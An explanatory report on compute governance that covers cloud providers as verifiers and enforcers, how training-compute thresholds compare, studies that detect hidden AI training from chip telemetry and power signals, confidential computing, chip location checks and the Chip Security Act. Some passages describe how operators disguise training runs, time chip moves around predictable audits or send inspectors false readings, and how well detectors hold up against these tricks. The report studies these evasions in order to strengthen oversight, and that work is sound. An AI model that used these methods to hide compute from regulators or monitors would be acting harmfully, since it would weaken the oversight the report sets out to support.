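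### Four roles for a cloud provider

In their 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues argued that governments could use cloud providers as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Suppose a law required an AI developer to report any training run above a certain size. As a securer, its cloud provider would protect the developer's model from theft. As a record keeper, the provider would store the developer's identity and chip use for investigators to consult after an incident. As a verifier, it would compare the developer's report with the activity on its machines. As an enforcer, it could refuse the developer more chips until the developer filed the report.

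The paper rates record keeping as highly feasible because providers already do much of it. Providers can cut off a customer's account just as easily, but they can't block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. According to the paper, the usual security protections are probably good enough against opportunistic attackers if the customer also meets its own responsibilities, but not against well-funded experts.

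Verification depends on two measurements. Workload classification identifies the kind of job a customer is running, such as training a model or using a finished one to answer users' questions (inference). Compute accounting estimates how many calculations the job has used. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the hours of use and an assumed utilization, which is the share of top speed that the job achieves. Counters inside the chips, or measurements of memory traffic and power, can refine this estimate.

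Heim and colleagues suggested that B ask large customers to declare what they are running, check the declarations with automatic classification, and investigate when the result is uncertain. They cited research in which classifiers distinguished AI jobs built on ten different model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But they noted that researchers had mostly generated the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high in practice. If B checked 2,000 large jobs a month and 10 broke a rule, a 5 percent error rate would lead B to flag about 100 compliant jobs while catching nine or ten of the ones that broke a rule.

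A cloud provider may also be reluctant to check a large developer that is one of its biggest customers. Some developers run their own data centers, so they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover this internal use as well, but a regulator would then rely on the developer's own records.

### What the thresholds amount to

BIS's threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP is a computing speed, whereas most laws on frontier AI count the total calculations in a training run. Comparing them requires dividing the TPP by the length in bits of the numbers the chips work on. With 16-bit numbers, which are common in training, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

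A cluster never runs at its top speed for long, partly because chips wait for data from each other. At 35 percent utilization for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

7.5 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.35 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

California's SB 53 and similar state laws apply from 10^26 training operations. A customer at the BIS threshold would need about 12 years to perform that many, and more than a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which would halve both times.

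| Threshold | Nvidia H100s needed | What B can detect | What B can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | 758, for any length of time | A customer with access to this much computing power | Hidden Chinese ownership; chips the customer rents from unrelated operators |
| 10^25 operations | About 3,700 for 90 days | A customer that could have done this much training on B's machines | Training on other companies' machines |
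| 10^26 operations | About 37,000 for 90 days | The same, at ten times the scale | The same, and dangerous models that took less computing |

The last two rows assume 35 percent utilization and 16-bit numbers. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of about 60,000 H100s for 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilization, but the chip's top 16-bit speed implies about 38,000 under the same assumptions.

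BIS describes its threshold as a level of computing power that companies can use to train or run advanced models, which is defensible even though the threshold is far below 10^26. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its 2024 V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A customer with 757 H100s, one short of the threshold, could supply that many hours in about five months. The BIS threshold may therefore be too high to stop a patient customer from training a useful model, although that customer would not come close to SB 53's threshold.

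A cloud provider can be most certain when a customer's total is low. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days, even perfect utilization gives less than 10^25 operations, so the customer can't have passed 10^26 on that provider's machines. If the customer rents 20,000 for the same period, the total could be about 5 × 10^25 operations at 35 percent utilization or about 1.5 × 10^26 at full speed. The provider would need the chips' activity records, or the customer's own report, to tell which. The customer could also have used the chips to serve users or to train ten smaller models rather than one large one.

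A cloud provider can measure only the computing done on its own machines. Anthropic rents from at least five companies, and nobody outside a developer necessarily adds up its use across all its providers. Heim and colleagues recommended that providers record computing speed as well as total operations, so that they would notice a customer with enough chips for a frontier run even if it did only part of the run with them. They also recommended a standard reporting format so that a regulator could combine the records.

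### Tests of whether monitoring can recognize training

Researchers published three tests of workload classification in 2026, with sensors in different places. All three included operators who tried to disguise training.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They sampled nine of these once a second across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, then trained a classifier to distinguish training from other jobs. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the jobs that weren't training. Detailed profiling tools can reveal more, but the paper cites one monitoring system whose tool added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to running time.

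Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds improving both the classifier and the disguises. To simulate an evader using a new disguise, they trained the classifier without one type of disguise at a time, then tested it on the missing type. Detection fell below 90 percent for five of the 20 types, and accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases.

This method works better for B than for a government inspector. A customer that rents virtual machines from B normally controls only its own software, so it can't easily alter readings that B takes from outside those machines. An operator such as K, the Norwegian data center, controls everything and could send an inspector false readings. According to the paper, the method would need tamper-resistant hardware in that case. The experiments used no more than eight chips at a time, so they provide little direct evidence about a run on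 20,000.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in an Nvidia H200's power cables with a clamp-on probe, which doesn't rely on the operator's software. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each time with a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule based on a brief dip in power during training raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

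But all the recordings came from one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site. Probing every chip in a large cluster would be expensive. If the inspector probed only a sample, the operator could train on the other chips, unless the inspector could choose the sample without warning.

A meter on the whole building is much more practical. Training chips typically alternate in unison between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a technique from sonar to follow this rhythm as it drifts. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings at two readings a second, with a 1 percent false alarm rate.

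A 1 percent false-alarm rate is still high for constant monitoring, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and an innocent data center would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a day's readings cuts the rate to 0.1 percent per run, and the method still catches at least 87 percent of runs that use the strongest disguise the researchers found. That disguise didn't slow the chips, but in small experiments training with it needed roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. An operator would be reluctant to use that much extra computing for a frontier model.

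These results come from simulated power data in which the main job used 90 percent of the computing power. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector. If a provider rents to 50 customers, a training run could be much harder to pick out, and a building-wide meter couldn't show which customer was responsible. Data center operators also have a legitimate reason to smooth these power swings, because the swings can strain the electrical grid.

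*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power use alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations. The two later studies suggest that it can if the meter records the pattern of power use as well as the amount. But this doesn't help much with the November export rule, which applies to inference as well as training. The rule's exemption for recommender systems depends on what a model produces, which these studies weren't designed to measure.

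### Hiding data from the cloud provider

In confidential computing, the processor decrypts the customer's code and data only inside a protected area, where the software B uses to manage the machine can't read them. Nvidia's H100 and some data center processors from AMD and Intel support this. Before A sends its weights, the hardware reports which software is running and signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A checks the report and releases the decryption key for its weights only if the software is what it expects.

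This would protect A from an engineer at B with administrator rights over A's machines, a problem that A's contracts handle badly. But A would have to trust D and the makers of the other processors instead. Physical access also remains dangerous. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems. A technician at building operator C might be able to do the same.

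The protection also limits oversight, though perhaps less than it seems to. Providers already avoid looking at customers' data without permission, except to maintain the system or obey a legal order. With confidential computing, B might have nothing readable to hand over under such an order. But B could still count the chips and hours and measure power and network traffic, which would be enough to account for compute and probably to classify the workload.

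Signed reports could give a cloud provider some of the information it can't see directly. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer might prove to its provider or a regulator that it ran a particular safety test, or whether it used a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and methods for training runs were less developed than those for tests of finished models. One proposal for verifying training data required the developer to share sensitive information with the checker.

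Even a perfect signed report would cover only the chips that produced it. A could prove that it ran approved software on 2,000 chips, but not that it had no others. Someone would also have to examine the software beforehand, because a signature shows only which program ran. K couldn't use signed reports to show server maker E who owns K's customers, because a chip has no record of who owns the company using it.

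### Checking where a chip is

Chip makers could learn more after a sale if the chips helped confirm their location. One method, ping-based location verification, measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and reference servers in known places (El Español, *A la caza del chip de IA*, 2026). The chip would sign its reply with a built-in key so that another machine couldn't answer for it.

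Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 kilometers. If a chip in Norway replies to a server in Oslo in 3 milliseconds, it is within about 300 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 8,000 kilometers away, would need at least 80 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A strict check would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time, because radio and laser links through the air or space are faster than fiber.

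The precision depends on how close the nearest server is and how directly the network connects it to the chip. If a chip in Bangkok replies to a server in the same city in 2 milliseconds, it can't be in China. If the nearest server is in Singapore and the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, a range that includes Hong Kong and Guangzhou. The method can usually show whether a chip is in the right region, but not which building it is in.

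Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025, already gives some of this information by letting customers monitor their chips across data centers. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country the chips were in, but didn't say whether it would work against smuggling. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for its neocloud customers (smaller cloud companies specializing in AI chips) outside the United States. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits.

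K would probably have to run this software, and Nvidia could then check that the chips it sold K were still in Norway. The requirement would be much less effective against a front company that never intended to install the software. It also wouldn't show whether a data center is serving barred customers. If Megaspeed rented chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies, a location check would show only that the chips were in Malaysia.

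### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks or something similar. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, and senators added a companion version to their annual defense bill, according to an advisory on Mondaq. On December 3, the act won the last approval it needed to go into the final defense bill, as did the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Chip Security Act isn't yet law, though Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

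The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as is practicable with available techniques. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chip makers would have to report credible information about diversion and that the department would study further safeguards.

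The act leaves the mechanism open. It could be a signal from the chip, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that facility inspections or companies' own attestations would also qualify. An attestation would add little to what sellers already collect, since the data center would again be vouching for itself. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the act calls for "periodic" audits, which needn't be random. An operator that knows when an inspection is coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also thinks a one-year deadline is far too slow for AI.

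The choice of mechanism also matters for chips smuggled out of the United States. The act covers chips that go abroad, but the smugglers in the Operation Gatekeeper case told sellers that some of their chips were for American customers. Inspections of foreign data centers wouldn't find those chips. A mechanism that D built into every chip could detect them if they connected to the internet in the wrong country, and a long period without any connection would also be a warning sign.

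### Objections to tracking and monitoring

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, recalled to MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that finding cooperative customers' chips is feasible. It is less clear whether a check would withstand an owner who tampers with the chip, so "untested" still seems fair in that case.

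Nvidia has also argued that diversion is negligible compared with the computing capacity China already has, but recent criminal cases make that harder to accept. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. On October 1, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

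Another fear is that a tracking feature would be a back door that secretly lets the manufacturer or the US government control the chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Supporters of tracking can reply that a chip can answer a timing signal without accepting any other command, and that the act would only locate chips, not turn them off. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced chip to verify its license before operating. Foreign buyers would reasonably see that as an off switch, and any flaw in it could let an attacker disable a data center.

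How much privacy a customer loses depends on what the sensor records. K gave its address when it ordered the chips, so D learns little new about an honest customer from a location check. Power and activity readings can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, so an inspector's probe could also be used to steal them. A slower sensor would reduce that risk, and their classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. A building meter that takes two readings a second should reveal far less still.

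Monitoring itself may be fairly cheap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that signals from chips were the cheapest of the act's options, according to Infobae. Reading Nvidia's built-in counters doesn't measurably slow a job. Most of the expense would come from following up on alarms. Much of it would fall on customers who had done nothing wrong, and they might have to show a regulator confidential work to prove it.
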